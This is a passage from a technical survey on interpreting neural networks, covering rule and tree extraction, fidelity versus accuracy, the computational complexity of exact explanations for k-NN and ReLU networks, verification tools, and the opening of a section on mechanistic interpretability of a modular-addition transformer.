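Towell and Shavlik tested the method on two DNA problems. One was to recognise promoters, short sequences that start gene expression. The method extracted nine rules from a network with about 3,000 links, whereas a method of the older kind typically produced more than 300. The nine rules are not easy to read, since several of them add and subtract weighted counts of matching letters. But they showed that the trained network had learned to ignore the textbook rules' conditions on the twist of the DNA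 helix. Another method, which revised the textbook rules without using a network, dropped the same conditions.

On the training examples, the extracted rules gave the same answer as the network 99 per cent of the time for promoters and 93 per cent for the other problem. But where the network was wrong, they agreed with it only 10 and 31 per cent of the time, respectively. Because the rules leave out most of the network's mistakes, they are a poor guide to when it will fail. They can still be good classifiers, and on the second problem they were slightly more accurate than the networks on new examples.

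The same kind of reading works on the example network for the four points. When the features are 0 or 1, the first hidden unit is on if at least one feature is 1, and the second is on if both are 1. The output is positive when the first unit is on and the second is off, so the extracted rule is "exactly one feature is 1". The obvious way to extend this rule to the rest of the square is to round each feature, which gives "exactly one feature exceeds 0.5". This is the 1-NN rule again, so it agrees with the network on all four training points but on only 75 per cent of the unit square.

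### Fitting a tree to the network's answers

A decision tree is a series of questions about an input. Each answer leads to another question or to a leaf, which gives the class. TREPAN, the algorithm that Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, introduced, builds such a tree by using the network as an oracle, a source of answers whose workings don't matter:

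1. Replace the labels of the training examples with the network's answers.
2. Choose the leaf where another question could help most. Its score is the share of inputs that reach it, multiplied by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree.
3. Collect at least 1,000 inputs that reach this leaf. If there are too few training examples, make up new inputs that fit the answers so far, and ask the network to classify them.
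4. Find the question about a single feature that best separates the network's classes, then try to improve it by adding conditions, which turns it into "at least *m* of these *n*".
5. Replace the leaf with this question and two new leaves. If the network gives nearly all inputs at a new leaf the same class, leave that leaf alone from then on.
6. Go back to step 2, until there is nothing left to split or the tree has 15 questions.

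A leaf that receives 40 per cent of the inputs and differs from the network on a tenth of them scores 0.04. One that receives 10 per cent and differs on half scores 0.05, so TREPAN splits that one first. In ordinary tree algorithms, each question divides the training examples further, so the later questions are chosen using very few of them. The made-up inputs in step 3 solve this problem.

Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN with C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns a tree directly from the data. The networks had one hidden layer of at most 40 units.

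| Data set | Network's accuracy | C4.5 tree's accuracy | TREPAN tree's accuracy | TREPAN tree's fidelity | Questions, C4.5 | Questions, TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

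Fidelity here is the percentage of test examples on which the tree and the network give the same answer. The TREPAN trees were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on all four data sets, although the difference on the promoters data set could be due to chance. Building a tree from a network's answers can therefore make it more accurate than building it from the raw data alone. TREPAN does not require a particular network design, and Craven and Shavlik point out that it could also extract trees from nearest-neighbour classifiers.

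TREPAN draws each feature of its made-up inputs separately from that feature's distribution in the training data, so it may produce unlikely combinations, such as a person who is 1.95 m tall and weighs 45 kg. Training hardly constrains the network's answers on such inputs, and the tree may use some of its 15 questions to describe answers that nobody will need.

### Fidelity, accuracy, coverage and size

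Accuracy measures how well a surrogate's predictions match the true classes, while fidelity measures how well they match the network's predictions. Coverage is the share of inputs to which at least one of the surrogate's rules applies, and size is the number of rules, questions or conditions it contains. Improving one of these measures often makes another worse.

Suppose there are two classes and the network is right 90 per cent of the time. A surrogate with a fidelity of 90 per cent, meaning that it agrees with the network on 90 per cent of inputs, can have any accuracy from 80 to 100 per cent. Its accuracy is 80 per cent if it disagrees only where the network is right, and 100 per cent if it disagrees only where the network is wrong. A surrogate therefore loses fidelity whenever it corrects one of the network's mistakes.

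A surrogate must trade size against fidelity whenever its rules are poorly suited to the shape of the boundary. The example network labels a point positive when x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.5 and 1.5, which is a slanted band. A tree that tests one coordinate at a time can draw only horizontal and vertical boundaries, so it has to approximate the band's edges with steps.

| Surrogate | Questions | Training points on which it agrees | Fidelity on the unit square |
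|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 0 | 2 of 4 | 75% |
| Positive if exactly one coordinate exceeds 0.5 | 3 | 4 of 4 | 75% |
| Negative if both coordinates are below ⅓ or both above ⅔, otherwise positive | 4 | 4 of 4 | 91.7% |
| Staircase with 12 steps along each edge | 48 | 4 of 4 | 99% |
| Staircase with 125 steps along each edge | 500 | 4 of 4 | 99.9% |
| Positive if x₁ + x₂ is between 0.5 and 1.5 | 2 (slanted) | 4 of 4 | 100% |

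With *n* well-placed steps along each edge, the tree needs 4*n* questions and classifies 1/(8*n* + 4) of the square differently from the network. Making that fraction ten times smaller takes about ten times as many questions. TREPAN's "at least *m* of *n*" questions don't help, because they count conditions on single coordinates and cannot add the coordinates together.

A fidelity figure can mean little on its own, as the top two rows show. The band covers three quarters of the square, so a surrogate that always answers "positive" has the same fidelity over the square as one that classifies all four training points correctly. Similarly, if a network classifies 95 per cent of patients as healthy, a surrogate that always answers "healthy" has a fidelity of 95 per cent. The figure also depends on which inputs are counted, which is why the second surrogate has both 100 and 75 per cent. Fidelity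 on a sample is only an estimate, and proving that a rule agrees with a network on every input can take an enormous amount of computation.

### Recent methods

*CORTEX* (Kopanja, Savić and Longo, 2025) compares rule-extraction methods on eight public data sets with 8 to 22 features, using networks with one or two hidden layers. The paper's own method, also called CORTEX, fits a tree that penalizes mistakes on rare classes more heavily. With 900 examples of one class and 100 of another, the penalty is 10 for missing a rare example and 1.11 for missing a common one. A leaf with eight common examples and one rare one gets the rare label, because mislabelling the eight common examples adds up to a penalty of 8.9, which is less than 10. The tree's label then differs from the network's on eight of the nine examples, so giving rare classes more weight can reduce the tree's fidelity to the network.

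The results for a data set of wines with seven classes illustrate the conflicts. A two-layer network classified the wines correctly only 48.6 per cent of the time. The figures are averages over 100 runs.

| Method | Rules | Conditions per rule | Coverage | Fidelity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RxREN | 2 | 3.0 | 100% | 46.9% | 36.7% |
| CORTEX | 22 | 4.9 | 100% | 85.7% | 47.9% |
| Standard tree | 144 | 8.7 | 100% | 100% | 48.6% |
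| C4.5-PANE | 805 | 10.6 | 100% | 93.7% | 48.2% |
| REFNE | 6,308 | 2.0 | 70.6% | 55.4% | 31.8% |

CORTEX was almost as accurate as the network, but disagreed with it on one wine in seven. REFNE's rules were short, but there were 6,308 of them, too many to read, and they still left 29 per cent of the wines unclassified. Across all eight data sets, CORTEX needed between 10 and 53 rules on average, and its fidelity ranged from 84 to 99.9 per cent. The highest fidelity was on a mushroom data set, where the network made no mistakes.

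These fidelities are probably too high. Kopanja and colleagues built the surrogates from the test examples and the network's outputs for them, and they seem to have measured fidelity on the same examples. A tree that can grow without limit fits almost any set of outputs, which would explain the standard tree's perfect score on every data set.

*xDNN(ASP)* (Trieu and Son, 2026) extracts rules from the network's individual units. It first fits a small tree that predicts the class from the activations of the last hidden layer. Each condition in this tree, such as "this unit's output is at most −0.37", becomes a yes-or-no label, which another tree predicts from the layer before. This continues back to the inputs, and the trees together form a logic program.

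They demonstrate the method on a network with hidden layers of four and two units, trained on the four points. The six extracted rules simplify to "negative if both features are at most 0 or both are above 0", which is correct for all four points. But the features only took the values 0 and 1 in training, and the tree algorithm happened to put the threshold at 0 instead of halfway between them. The extracted rule therefore labels (0.01, 0.99) negative. The network almost certainly labels it positive, because the network's output changes continuously and is positive at (0, 1).

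In their main experiments, Trieu and Son used two artificial data sets with ten features between 0 and 1. The parity of two rounded features determines the class in one set, and the parity of three determines it in the other. The most accurate rules came from networks with one hidden layer of 128 units.

| Data set | Network's accuracy | Extracted rules' accuracy | Accuracy of a tree learned from the data |
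|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of two features | 96.3% | 94.0% | 84.4% |
| Parity of three features | 91.9% | 83.4% | 52.3% |

The tree learned directly from the data did badly because it picks one question at a time, and in a parity problem no single feature is informative about the class. The rules did much better, but Trieu and Son use "fidelity" to mean a comparison of the network's accuracy with that of the rules. With accuracies of 91.9 and 83.4 per cent, the two could agree on anywhere from 75 to 91.5 per cent of inputs. Trieu and Son don't report the number of rules, but they say that the program grows in proportion to the network and may be hard to inspect by eye.

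Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, avoids approximation by training networks that are also logical formulas. In Łukasiewicz logic, truth values run from 0 to 1. "Not a" is 1 − a, "a and b" is max{0, a + b − 1}, and "a or b" is min{1, a + b}. A unit that adds two inputs, subtracts 1 and clips the result to [0, 1] computes exactly "a and b". If training can push every weight to −1, 0 or 1, with suitable biases, one can read an exact formula off the network.

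In Leandro's experiments, this worked completely on only one of six data sets. That was MONK-3, an artificial test with 432 possible inputs, and the formula amounts to "positive unless the body is octagonal or the jacket is blue". It is right for 97.2 per cent of the inputs, although the average over ten runs was only 71.4 per cent. Leandro blames the remaining 2.8 per cent on wrong labels. More likely, the formula misses a clause in the rule behind MONK-3, which makes figures with a green jacket and a sword positive too. Exactly 12 of the 432 inputs, or 2.8 per cent, depend on that clause. An extracted rule can thus describe a network perfectly and still omit part of the true rule, and reading it would not reveal the omission.

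Another formula, for heart disease, uses five of 22 inputs. With every feature scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it works out as

a = max{0, 1 − blood pressure − ST depression − narrowed vessels},

b = max{0, peak heart rate − narrowed vessels − no chest pain},

score = max{0, 1 − a − b},

where ST depression is a change in the heart's electrical signal during exercise, and a score above 0.5 means disease. One can see at once that a patient with the maximum number of narrowed vessels always scores 1. The formula was right for 85 per cent of 61 test patients. That run was exceptional, since the three training methods averaged between 57 and 61 per cent, and calling everyone healthy would have been right for 61 per cent. The formula is also still a neural network, with two hidden units, and it is readable mainly because it is so small.

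None of these studies extracts rules from an image classifier, and their largest network has 128 hidden units.

### Exact trees

*Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network has an equivalent decision tree, with 100 per cent fidelity on all inputs. The tree goes through the hidden units layer by layer and tests whether each one is on. Given the results of the earlier tests, each test is a linear inequality in the features. Each leaf corresponds to one on/off pattern, for which the network's output is a linear function of the features, and the sign of that function gives the class. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) gives an algorithm for building the tree when the network has a single output.

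For the four-point network, with s = x₁ + x₂, the tree first tests whether s is above 0. If not, the class is negative. If so, it tests whether s is above 1, then whether s is below 1.5 if it is, or above 0.5 if it isn't. The tests at 0 and 1 come from the units' hinges and don't affect the class, so the tree reduces to the two slanted tests in the table of surrogates.

Such a tree can be informative for a small network. In *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, Aytekin (2022) converted a network that had learned to compute x² using two hidden layers of two units each. Removing impossible branches reduced the tree from 16 leaves to 5. The tree shows that the network computes −3.67x − 3.22 when x is below −1.16 and 3.47x − 2.83 when x is above 1, so it had not learned that x² is symmetric.

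Larger networks produce much larger trees. Aytekin notes that 64 units in the first layer alone produce 2⁶⁴ branches before any pruning. Most of these may be impossible, but Gaines and Bi counted about 5 million regions in a network of four 16-unit layers, and its tree would still need a leaf for each region, except where neighbouring leaves can merge. Every question in the tree also involves all the features, so a single question about a small greyscale image has 784 weights.

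*Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) shows that a network with *M* units can represent a tree with 2^*M* leaves, because many branches share the same units. Ten units are enough for 1,024 leaves. Writing out the tree repeats the shared parts in every branch, so the exact tree is longer than the network and hides some of the network's structure. Following one path through the tree is no easier than running the network by hand, because it requires the same sums.

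*Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) presents a conversion algorithm but describes the resulting trees as "possibly too complex to understand". Monke and colleagues use the trees to calculate how much each feature contributes to an answer, and expect that networks for images may still be too large to convert.

### Explaining a network or replacing it

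Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) rejects this approach for decisions with serious consequences. In Leandro's summary, Rudin argues that people should require models that are readable by construction instead of explaining ones that aren't. An approximate explanation can be systematically wrong, and people who rely on it may have no way to notice.

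The four-point network shows how this can happen even where the surrogate gives the right answer. Both the network and the rule "exactly one coordinate exceeds 0.5" classify (0.2, 0.9) as positive. Someone who wants a negative result might conclude from the rule that lowering x₂ to 0.45 would be enough, but the network would still classify the point as positive because its coordinates would sum to 0.65. If this were a loan application, the explanation would seem plausible, but an applicant who acted on it would get the same decision again.

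The best case for surrogates is that a partial explanation can suggest an idea to check by other means. Trieu and Son counted how often each hidden unit appeared in the program they extracted for the parity of three features, and found that a few units accounted for most of the appearances. They then trained a new network with 10 hidden units instead of 128, and it was just as accurate (92.1 per cent). The program didn't have to be completely faithful, because they could test the idea by measuring the new network's accuracy. Biologists can also investigate the dropped conditions on the twist of DNA in the laboratory, but an applicant refused a loan usually can't run such a test.

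TREPAN's success is also compatible with Rudin's position. If the extracted tree is nearly as accurate as the network, one can use the tree to make the decisions and discard the network. Fidelity then no longer matters, because the tree is the model. On the heart disease data, this would have lowered accuracy by 2.7 percentage points, which some hospitals might accept. The case for keeping the network is stronger where accuracy would fall much further. Leandro's networks, which are readable by construction, mostly did no better on heart disease than calling everyone healthy, although this may reflect the training methods more than a limitation of readable models in general. For photographs, a short rule about individual pixels is unlikely to work at all.

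A surrogate with high fidelity can still lack what makes the network better than a simple model. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear surrogate to its predictions. Because costs are numbers rather than classes, fidelity was measured by R², the share of variation that a model accounts for. The surrogate had an R² of 0.92 for the network's predictions. For the actual costs, the network scored 0.87, a linear model fitted directly to the data scored 0.78, and the surrogate scored only 0.67.

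As expected, the surrogate did worse than the direct linear model, which is by definition the best linear fit to its training data, but the size of the gap is striking. In another experiment, on Californian house prices, the surrogate's fidelity was about 0.65 in both middle-income and high-income areas, even though its predictions were clearly worse than the network's in middle-income areas and better in high-income areas, where the network had no training data.

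Eshbaugh concludes that fidelity is informative about the network's behaviour, not about the task. A defender of surrogates can accept this, because an auditor wants to know what the network does, including its mistakes. For example, if a surrogate for the network that classifies cows and camels consisted of the rule "grass means cow", both the surrogate and the network would be wrong about cows on sand.

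## How hard it is to compute an exact explanation

A surrogate only approximates a network, so an explanation based on it can be wrong about the case being explained. An exact explanation describes the classifier itself and holds without exception. The computation needed to find one depends on the question, the kind of classifier and, for *k*-NN, the distance measure.

### Three questions about one answer

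A sufficient reason is a set of features whose values alone guarantee the classifier's answer, so every input that shares those values gets the same class. A counterfactual is an altered input that gets a different class. For any answer, we can ask whether a given set of features is a sufficient reason, what the smallest sufficient reason is, and what is the smallest change that produces a counterfactual.

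*Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 1-NN classifier that stores all eight three-bit strings, with 011, 101 and 111 labelled positive and the rest negative. A string is therefore positive when its third bit is 1 and at least one other bit is also 1.

The string 000 is negative. Its third bit is a sufficient reason, because no string that ends in 0 is positive. Its first two bits together are another, because 000 and 001 are both negative. Neither of those two bits is enough alone, since 011 and 101 are positive. Both reasons are minimal, meaning no bit can be left out of either, but only the third bit is a minimum reason, the smallest there is. The closest counterfactuals, 011 and 101, each change two bits.

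To find a minimal reason, a program can start with all the features and try to drop them one at a time, keeping a feature only if the answer could change without it. This takes one check per feature, but the result depends on the order. For example, the program ends with the other two bits if it tries to drop the third bit first, but with the third bit alone if it tries that bit last.

Some answers have no short reason. If the class is the parity of ten bits, changing any bit changes the class, so the only sufficient reason is all ten bits.

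### What "hard" means

A method runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Trying every set of features takes longer than that, because the number of sets doubles with each added feature. An image with 784 pixels has about 10²³⁶ possible sets.

A yes-or-no question is in NP if every "yes" has evidence that one can check in polynomial time, and in coNP if every "no" does. Whether an input has a counterfactual with at most five changes is an NP question, because anyone can check a proposed counterfactual by running the classifier on it. Whether a set of features suffices to determine the class is a coNP question, because one input with the same values for those features and a different class proves that the set does not suffice. If the set does suffice, there may be no short proof.

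The class Σ₂ᵖ is one level above NP and coNP. It includes the question "Does a network's answer have a sufficient reason with at most five features?" Someone can name the features, but checking that they suffice is itself a coNP question.

A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Almost nobody expects a polynomial-time method for NP-complete or coNP-complete problems. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems would probably not be easy even with a subroutine that solved every NP problem instantly.

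### From linear classifiers to networks

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, settled the three questions for linear classifiers, decision trees and ReLU networks with yes/no features. The results for *k*-NN come from the 2026 paper and apply to odd *k*.

| Classifier | Does this set suffice? | Smallest sufficient reason | Smallest change |
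|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| Decision tree | polynomial | NP-complete | polynomial |
| *k*-NN, Euclidean distance, any fixed *k* | polynomial | NP-complete | polynomial |
| *k*-NN, Manhattan distance, *k* = 1 | polynomial | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| *k*-NN, Manhattan distance, fixed *k* ≥ 3 | coNP-complete | NP-hard | NP-complete |
| *k*-NN, yes/no features, *k* = 1 | polynomial | NP-complete | NP-complete |
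| *k*-NN, yes/no features, fixed *k* ≥ 3 | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete |
| ReLU network | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete |

Sorting the features by how much they contribute to the answer is enough to explain a linear classifier exactly. Suppose an input is positive when 3x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ is at least 2.5. For the input (1, 1, 1), x₁ contributes most and is enough on its own because its contribution of 3 exceeds 2.5. We can find the smallest change that reverses the answer by setting features to 0, starting with the largest contribution. Setting x₁ to 0 leaves a total of 3, and setting x₂ to 0 as well leaves 1, so two changes are needed.

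In a decision tree, a program can check whether a set of features is sufficient to determine the class by discarding the branches that contradict their values and seeing whether the remaining leaves all give the same class. It can find the smallest change that would alter the class by finding the leaf of another class that requires changing the fewest features. But there is no known efficient method for finding the smallest sufficient set of features, even though people often treat trees as the standard example of a readable classifier.

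Networks are harder to explain exactly because they can represent any logical formula at about the same size. For inputs that are 0 or 1, ReLU(1 − x) computes "not x", and ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) computes "x₁ and x₂". Hard questions about formulas therefore become hard questions about networks. Depth can add to the difficulty. Under a standard type of assumption, and with a limit on the number of digits in the weights, Barceló and colleagues proved in 2020 that finding the smallest input change that alters the output is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6.

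### Why the distance measure matters

With Euclidean distance and a fixed *k*, all three questions are easier to answer for *k*-NN than for a network, although finding the smallest sufficient reason is still NP-complete. With yes/no features and *k* of 3 or more, *k*-NN has the same three entries in the table as a network.

Euclidean distance makes exact explanations easier to compute because the walls between cells are flat, so the inputs of each class form a union of convex pieces, each described by linear inequalities. To check whether a set of features guarantees the class, an algorithm fixes their values and solves a linear program for each piece of the other class, to see whether the piece contains a matching input. To find the closest counterfactual, it computes the nearest point in each of those pieces and keeps the closest.

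But the number of pieces grows quickly with *k*. In the method of Barceló and colleagues, each piece comes from choosing (*k* + 1)/2 examples from the winning class and (*k* − 1)/2 from the losing class. With 500 examples in each class, there are 500 pieces for *k* = 1, about 62 million for *k* = 3 and about 2.6 trillion for *k* = 5. Their results also show that, for counterfactuals, the exponent in the running time probably has to grow with *k*, and that the problem is NP-complete if *k* is not fixed in advance. This makes the favourable result for Euclidean distance less useful, because *k* has to grow with the training set for the error of *k*-NN to approach the lowest possible.

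Manhattan distance adds up the absolute differences between features without squaring them. With this distance, finding the smallest change is NP-complete for 1-NN even if there are only two stored examples. Suppose a feature is 0 in the query, 2.5 in the negative example and 3 in the positive one. Raising it from 0 to 2.5 brings the query equally closer to both examples, so only the last step, from 2.5 to 3, favours the positive one. Changing a feature is therefore close to all or nothing, with a fixed amount of change and a fixed benefit. Choosing which features to change so that the total change is smallest is the knapsack problem, which is NP-complete. Knapsack problems are easy when all the numbers are small, so this proof does not cover yes/no features. A separate proof shows that the problem is also hard for yes/no features, but that proof uses many stored examples.

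Checking a sufficient reason remains easy for 1-NN with either of these distances. The check keeps the query's values for the features in the set and copies all the others from a stored example of the other class, repeating this for each such example. Any mixture that changes the 1-NN classification shows that the set does not suffice. Testing only these mixtures is enough, because copying an example's features reduces the query's distance to that example at least as much as its distance to any other. This argument does not extend to *k* = 3, where two examples of the other class must be close at once and a query cannot copy both.

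All these results measure time relative to the size of the classifier, and a *k*-NN classifier may be much larger than a network that gives the same answers. A 1-NN classifier whose stored examples are bit strings needs all 1,024 strings to compute the parity of ten bits, while a network needs only ten hidden units. So a method that is fast relative to the number of stored examples can be slow relative to the size of the network.

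### Does *k*-NN explain itself?

People often call *k*-NN self-interpretable because it can show the examples behind each answer. Barceló and colleagues consider this too simple, since an example with hundreds of features may itself be hard to interpret.

The paper illustrates the point with a 1-NN classifier that stores MNIST images of handwritten 4s and 9s, with every pixel either black or white. The classifier correctly labels a new image "4" because the nearest stored image is a 4. Changing 13 of the new image's 784 pixels produces the closest counterfactual, which the classifier labels "9". Those 13 pixels show a structural difference between the two digits that a person could easily miss by looking only at the nearest neighbour.

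Finding such a counterfactual is NP-complete, so Barceló and colleagues used general-purpose solvers. On a 2020 laptop, exact explanations for 1-NN took less than two minutes with hundreds of features and about a thousand examples. They used random yes/no data to compare a solver based on integer quadratic programming with one that translated the problem into logical constraints. The quadratic solver performed better on larger problems, but it ran on eight processor threads and the other on one.

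The logical translation needs one constraint for every pair of examples with different labels. With 500 examples of each class, it needs 250,000 constraints, but the full MNIST training set would need about 324 million if one digit is compared with the other nine. The experiments also covered only *k* = 1, so they do not show how solvers would perform in the cases where computing an explanation is as hard as it is for neural networks.

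The claim that *k*-NN explains itself is therefore only partly true, since the method shows which examples it used for an answer but not which features mattered. Even this evidence is incomplete, because a neighbour counts only if all the other examples are farther away, and a person cannot see that from the neighbour alone. The claim is strongest for Euclidean distance and a small *k*, where a program can quickly find a minimal sufficient reason for any answer, a guarantee that has no equivalent for neural networks.

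### Checking a rule against a network

Someone who has extracted a rule from a network may want to know whether the network always obeys it. In *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, Wurm (2025) proves that this question is coNP-complete for ReLU networks, whether the rules use intervals for single features, slanted conditions or "at least M of N" conditions.

The proof starts from 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether any choice of true and false values satisfies every clause. Wurm turns a formula with *q* clauses into a network that uses the function

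clip(t) = ReLU(ReLU(t) − ReLU(t − 1)),

which leaves t alone between 0 and 1 and cuts it off outside that range. The network works as follows:

1. For each variable x, compute clip(2x − 1) to represent "x" and clip(1 − 2x) to represent "not x". At most one of them is above zero.
2. For each clause, add up the values of its three parts and clip the total.
3. Add up the *q* clause values, subtract *q* − 1 and apply ReLU.

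A clause value is at most 1, so the output can be above zero only if every clause value is above zero. Setting every part with a positive value to true then satisfies the formula. If some choice of values satisfies the formula, entering those values as zeros and ones gives an output of 1. The rule "the output is always below 1" is therefore correct exactly when no choice of values satisfies the formula, so a fast method for checking rules would also solve 3SAT quickly.

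The two clauses "a or b" and "not a or not b" give a network that outputs 1 at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and 0 at (0, 0) and (1, 1), so it solves the four-point problem. The input (1, 0) refutes the rule. If we add the clauses "a or not b" and "not a or b", no input satisfies all four, so the output is 0 everywhere and the rule is correct. Checking this by trying every input takes four attempts with two variables, but about 10³⁰ with a hundred.

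A rule can be shown to be wrong by giving the on/off pattern of the network's units at a counterexample. The network is linear within that pattern, so a linear program can find the counterexample quickly, which puts the problem in coNP. The proof also works for real-valued features, so networks do not become as easy to explain as Euclidean *k*-NN when features can take any value.

It is coNP-hard to check that a set of interval rules is consistent. Wurm also proves that no finite set of such rules can determine a ReLU network's exact numerical output everywhere unless the output is constant, because one can always change the output slightly without breaking a rule. The rules can still determine the class of every input, which is all most people want from them.

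### Explaining the whole classifier

*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) compares explanations of one answer with explanations of the whole classifier. A set of features is sufficient for the whole classifier only if it determines the answer for every input, so changing the other features never changes the answer.

Explaining a whole classifier avoids a major difficulty of explaining a single answer, which can have an enormous number of minimal reasons. If a classifier answers "positive" when at least 10 of 20 features are 1, and all 20 are, then any 10 of them form a minimal reason, so there are 184,756 minimal reasons. Bassan and colleagues proved that a whole classifier has only one minimal set of features. A program that drops unnecessary features one at a time, in any order, therefore ends with the smallest set.

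| Classifier | Smallest set for one answer | Smallest set for the whole classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Decision tree | NP-complete | polynomial |
| ReLU network | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

For linear classifiers, by contrast, it is hard to tell whether a feature ever matters, because a feature with a small weight matters only if some combination of the others comes very close to the threshold. Suppose three yes/no features have weights 10, 10 and 1. If the total must reach 15, the third feature never matters. If it must reach 11, the third feature decides the answer whenever exactly one of the others is present. With many different weights, finding out whether such a combination exists is a version of the subset-sum problem, which is also NP-complete.

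The definition is so strict that a feature has to be in the set even if it affects only one answer in a billion. In the three-bit example, the set contains all three bits, which explains little. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, therefore study a looser requirement, that the chosen features preserve the answer with at least a certain probability.

Fixing another feature can lower the probability that a single answer stays the same, which makes the search for an explanation harder. If all eight three-bit strings are equally likely, a random one is negative with probability 62.5 per cent. The string 100 is negative, but fixing its first bit lowers that probability to 50 per cent, because only half of the strings that begin with 1 are negative. Fixing another feature cannot lower the probability averaged over all inputs. In this example, two random strings have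 the same class 53 per cent of the time, and 56 per cent if they share their first bit.

A program can thus keep dropping features until any further removal would push the average below the required level, and be certain that no smaller subset of the remaining features would reach that level. If the probabilities come from a fixed data set, this takes polynomial time for any classifier that runs quickly, including a large network. The same task for a single answer is NP-hard for networks and tree ensembles. If the features are also independent, a similar method can explain the whole classifier with a set of features whose size is within a constant factor of the smallest possible. For a single answer, no fast method can guarantee any such limit unless P = NP.

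Solving the easier problem does not explain individual decisions, though. A bank could use the average to decide which data it can stop collecting, but an applicant who is refused a loan needs a reason for that refusal. The method is also fast because it works through a finite list of cases, so its guarantee does not extend to inputs unlike those in the list.

### What verification tools can handle

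Hardness results describe how computing time grows in the worst cases, which may be rare in practice. They do not predict how long a particular network will take. They also have little to do with whether a person can understand the explanation. A sufficient reason with 300 pixels, for example, is exact but hard to read. Barceló and colleagues said in 2020 that they did not regard complexity as the definitive measure of interpretability.

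Verification tools are programs that try to prove or refute a statement about a network. Many of them compute bounds on the output over a whole region of inputs and split the region when the bounds are too loose. For example, suppose we want to prove that the four-point network, ReLU(s) − 2 ReLU(s − 1) − 0.5 with s = x₁ + x₂, labels every point positive if both features are between 0.4 and 0.6. Then s is between 0.8 and 1.2, so the first unit's output is at least 0.8 and the second's is at most 0.2. The network's output is therefore at least 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1. Because this bound is negative, it doesn't prove that every point is labelled positive.

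The tool then treats the second unit's two states separately. The output is s − 0.5 when the unit is off and 1.5 − s when it is on. It is at least 0.3 in both cases, which completes the proof. Each split can double the number of cases, so in the worst case the work grows exponentially with the number of units, but good bounds often make most of the splits unnecessary.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the current state of these tools. Thirteen tools competed on 3,618 questions about networks ranging from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest network was an image classifier with about 150,000 input values. The time limit averaged 20 minutes per question for this network, and about 100 seconds for networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters that classify small photographs. A tool may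 run out of time on many of the questions about networks of these sizes. α,β-CROWN, which combines bounds with splitting, won the competition. A two-person team built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with an AI coding agent.

A typical question in the competition is whether any image within a small distance of a given one gets a different class. Checking a sufficient reason is usually harder, because the free pixels can take any value and the bounds over such a large region are loose. Finding a sufficient reason also takes many checks. Dropping pixels one at a time from a 784-pixel image requires 784 checks, or about 22 hours at 100 seconds each.

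Computer arithmetic also limits how exact a result can be. Most proofs assume that a network computes with perfect precision, but real programs round numbers, and two programs can round them differently. An input very close to the decision boundary can therefore get one class from the verifier and another from the program that runs the network. The 2026 competition checked every counterexample with one fixed version of the software. If a counterexample missed the required output by no more than 0.0001, the tool that produced it still received full points, but the organisers did not count the counterexample as evidence against another tool's proof.

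## Reading the features and algorithms inside a network

A verification tool can prove or refute a statement about a network, but someone has to think of the statement first. One way to find statements worth checking is to look inside the network, identify the quantities it computes on the way to an answer, and work out how it combines them. Researchers call these quantities features and this kind of research mechanistic interpretability. Its best-known success is with a small network that learned to add.

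### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained small networks to add two numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113. This means subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more, so 70 + 60 gives 17. The task is a classification problem with 113 classes and 113² = 12,769 possible inputs. They trained each network on a random 30 per cent of the pairs and tested it on the rest.

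Each number is encoded as a separate symbol, so the input doesn't show that 70 comes after 69. Two different pairs are closest when they share a number in the same position, and such pairs always have different sums. 1-NN therefore gets practically every new pair wrong, as it did with parity.

The main network was a transformer with 512 hidden ReLU units. Besides ordinary layers, a transformer has attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the input using weights that depend on the input. The network soon classified all its training pairs correctly, but its test accuracy stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the data, then rose to nearly 100 per cent. This is an example of grokking.

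The method that Nanda and colleagues found in the weights places the numbers around a circle. For a whole number *k*, the frequency, let w = 2πk/113. The network then works roughly as follows:

1. Look up the sine and cosine of wa and wb, where a and b are the two numbers.
2. Combine them into cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and into sin(w(a + b)) by a similar formula.
3. For every possible answer c, compute cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).
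4. Do this for several frequencies, add up the results, and choose the c with the highest total.

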